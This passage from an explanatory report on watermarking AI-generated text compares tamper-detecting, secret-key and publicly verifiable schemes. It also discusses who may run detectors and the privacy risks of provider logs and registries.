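- **No watermark:** the robust score is low.

Feng and colleagues tested Cocktail on two small open models, with 500 texts for each combination of model and writing task. They set each threshold to give a 1% false positive rate. For the tampering tests, they replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens at random, or had another model reverse the sentiment of the text by changing a limited number of words. The table gives the results for one model writing news. Each ratio is the number of robust rounds per fragile round.

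| Scheme | Mark found after paraphrase | Reversed sentiment flagged | Random replacements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 86.0% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| SynthID-Text, one preceding token | 91.2% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Cocktail, 1:1 | 82.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Cocktail, 4:1 | 92.4% | 97.2% | 89.5% |

Across all models and tasks, Cocktail flagged at least 89.5% of the altered texts, while no scheme with a single signal flagged more than 23.1%. The two signals share the same entropy, so strengthening one weakens the other. With a 4:1 split between the signals, the robust signal did about as well as SynthID-Text under paraphrase, although the paraphraser either changed words or reordered the text, but not both.

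Piggyback spoofing is likely to be harder to detect than the edits in these tests. If someone replaces 15 of 300 tokens at random, the first change falls at about the 19th token on average, and nearly all the fragile signal after it is lost. A forger who needs to change only one word can choose where. If the forger changes "unsafe" at the 240th token, 80% of the fragile scores remain valid, and the altered answer could pass for an intact one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that edits near the end are a weakness and suggest scoring the later parts of a text separately.

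A "tampered" result can also come from many innocent changes. Someone who fixes a typo near the start of an answer, or quotes only its second paragraph, changes the preceding text on which every later fragile score depends. Before computing the scores, Cocktail removes invisible characters, converts lookalike letters to a standard form and ignores capitals and extra spaces, so that changes a reader can't see don't count as tampering. When Feng and colleagues replaced 30% of the eligible letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, the detector still found every mark and called only 1% of the texts tampered. Without this step, it found a third of the marks and wrongly reported tampering in every text where it found a mark.

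Bileve, an older scheme, writes a digital signature into a text's tokens. Software that later reads the text may divide the same words into different tokens, which can make the signature fail. When Feng and colleagues ran Bileve, the signature failed on 91.1% of unaltered texts.

Cocktail protects only partially against forged watermarks. Its fragile signal is hard to imitate, so a forgery should come out as "tampered" rather than "intact", but that result still attributes the text to a model that did not write it.

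### Secret keys and public ones

Running any of these detectors requires the provider's secret key, or access to someone who holds it. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues give two objections to this in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. A patient who wants to know whether an AI wrote a summary of their medical record would have to send the summary to the company. And a court trying to find out whether a company's model produced an inappropriate text shouldn't have to rely on the accused company's answer.

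Publishing the key would solve both problems, but Fairoze and colleagues warn that an attacker could then circulate masses of marked human writing until nobody trusted the detector. They use a pair of keys instead, as digital signatures do:

1. The model writes a short opening passage in the ordinary way.
2. The software hashes the passage, signs the hash with the provider's private key, and adds redundant bits so that the signature can survive a few errors.
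3. The model writes the rest in small blocks, one for each bit of the signature. The software hashes each block to a single bit and has the model try again if the bit is wrong.
4. Anyone can later hash the blocks to recover the signature and check it against the opening passage with the public key.

Each block has an even chance of giving the right bit, so the model needs two attempts per block on average. The redundant bits make up for blocks where the model has no real choice of words.

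A watermark that anyone can check is more fragile and needs a longer text. Fairoze and colleagues guarantee detection only if a long enough run of tokens remains unchanged. Many common digital signatures are 512 bits long. If each bit took four tokens, a signature would need 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, even without the redundant bits used for error correction. If someone changed one token in 200 at random, any particular run of that length would stay intact about once in 29,000 times, though error correction would recover some of the damaged runs. The method could suit a long report that people pass on unedited, but not the resident's 120-word answer about lead tests.

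It doesn't prevent every forgery either. The proof only rules out forged texts that share no long run of tokens with the model's real output. Someone could still copy a genuine signed passage into a longer document full of false claims, and the signature would be valid. The checking software would have to show which passage the signature covers.

The watermarks that the large providers have deployed for text all use secret keys. Rijo reports that OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, but that means publishing the method, which is safe as long as the key stays secret. Other companies could use the method with their own keys, but nobody outside OpenAI would gain the ability to test for OpenAI's mark.

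### Who could test text in late 2026

Most people have no way to test a text for Claude's watermark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Inspecting the text doesn't help, because the mark has no hidden characters, as Simons (2026) notes in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*. Anthropic and OpenAI each decide who may use their detectors.

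| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the text detector | Private preview | Open to applications since 5 October 2026, with case-by-case approval |
| Who may use it | Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, plus selected businesses that must check their own Claude output | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
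| Reason for the limit | Ties eligibility to the EU Code and gives no other reason | "The risk of missed watermarks and false positives" |
| What anyone can check | Signed metadata in files | Images and audio |

The newspaper could apply to Anthropic for access as a media organisation, and to OpenAI if it could show the right expertise. The resident would not qualify with either company. Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time.

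OpenAI's reason is sensible. Although limiting access doesn't lower the false positive rate, it keeps the results with people who are more likely to know that a hit can be wrong half the time. A school that ran every essay through a public detector might not know this. A public detector would also let someone who wanted to remove or fake a mark keep changing a text and resubmitting it until the result changed.

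If companies restrict who may run the check, outsiders can't verify their claims or contest a result. A student whose teacher relied on a match couldn't repeat the test. But according to Wilson Sonsini, signatories to the EU Code must let end users, businesses and authorities check whether content came from their systems, generally for free, and must not keep what people submit. For free-form text, though, PLMJ reads the Code as limiting access to specialists.

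Puccetti suggests a middle course for the European Commission, a central verifier run by a trusted authority. Anyone could submit a text, and the verifier would look for signed metadata and then query each participating provider's detector. Several trusted organisations could do the same job instead. Either arrangement would fit the Code's requirement that detection be interoperable by February 2027. But querying more detectors would produce more false positives. If 20 detectors each had a 1% false positive rate, about 18% of unmarked texts would trigger at least one of them. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.05%, and would therefore miss more marked text. The verifier would also send every submitted text to every provider, which makes the patient's privacy problem worse unless the providers let the verifier run their detectors itself.

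### Who answers a lookup, and who can see the log

Content identifiers need no secret key, but whoever runs the registry decides what a lookup returns. The operator could leave out a declaration, delay it, charge for access or refuse some users.

Signed declarations limit this power. If the registry returned an altered version of the museum's statement about the harbour photograph, the signature check would fail. The schoolbook editor can't check an empty result this way, because the registry returns the same result whether it has no record or is hiding one. Other organisations can address this by holding complete copies, so that a search of one copy reveals a record missing from another. A provider's watermark detector is harder to audit, since an outsider without the key can't verify either a positive or a negative result.

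Complete copies are reasonable for registries of published work but would be dangerous for a provider's log of past answers, which would contain medical questions, legal worries and drafts of private letters. A company that keeps such a log has to protect it from thieves, its own staff and demands for disclosure unrelated to provenance.

Searching the log can reveal private information even if nobody can read its contents directly. Suppose an employer receives an anonymous complaint and submits it to a chatbot provider's search tool. A watermark detector could tell the employer that a chatbot probably wrote it. A log search could also show when it was written and, if the provider linked its records to accounts, identify the employee. Puccetti describes a proposal that combines logging with a multi-bit watermark to trace text to a particular user. This would help the police find a fraudster,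 but it would also help the employer find the employee if the provider gave the wrong people access.

Storing only identifiers reduces the risk, because nobody can read a conversation from its hash. But someone who can guess the text can compute the hash of the guess and look it up. That is impractical for a long essay, but feasible for a form letter in which only the name and the diagnosis vary. Similarity hashes make guessing easier, because a guess that is wrong in a few places still produces a similar hash, and the searcher can refine it. A provider could reduce the risk further by limiting searches, ignoring short texts and deleting old records, though deletion also removes evidence that somebody might later need.

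The EU Code leaves these choices to the companies. It requires providers that adopt fingerprinting or logging to do so securely while preserving privacy, but Wilson Sonsini notes that it doesn't explain in detail how the measures should work.
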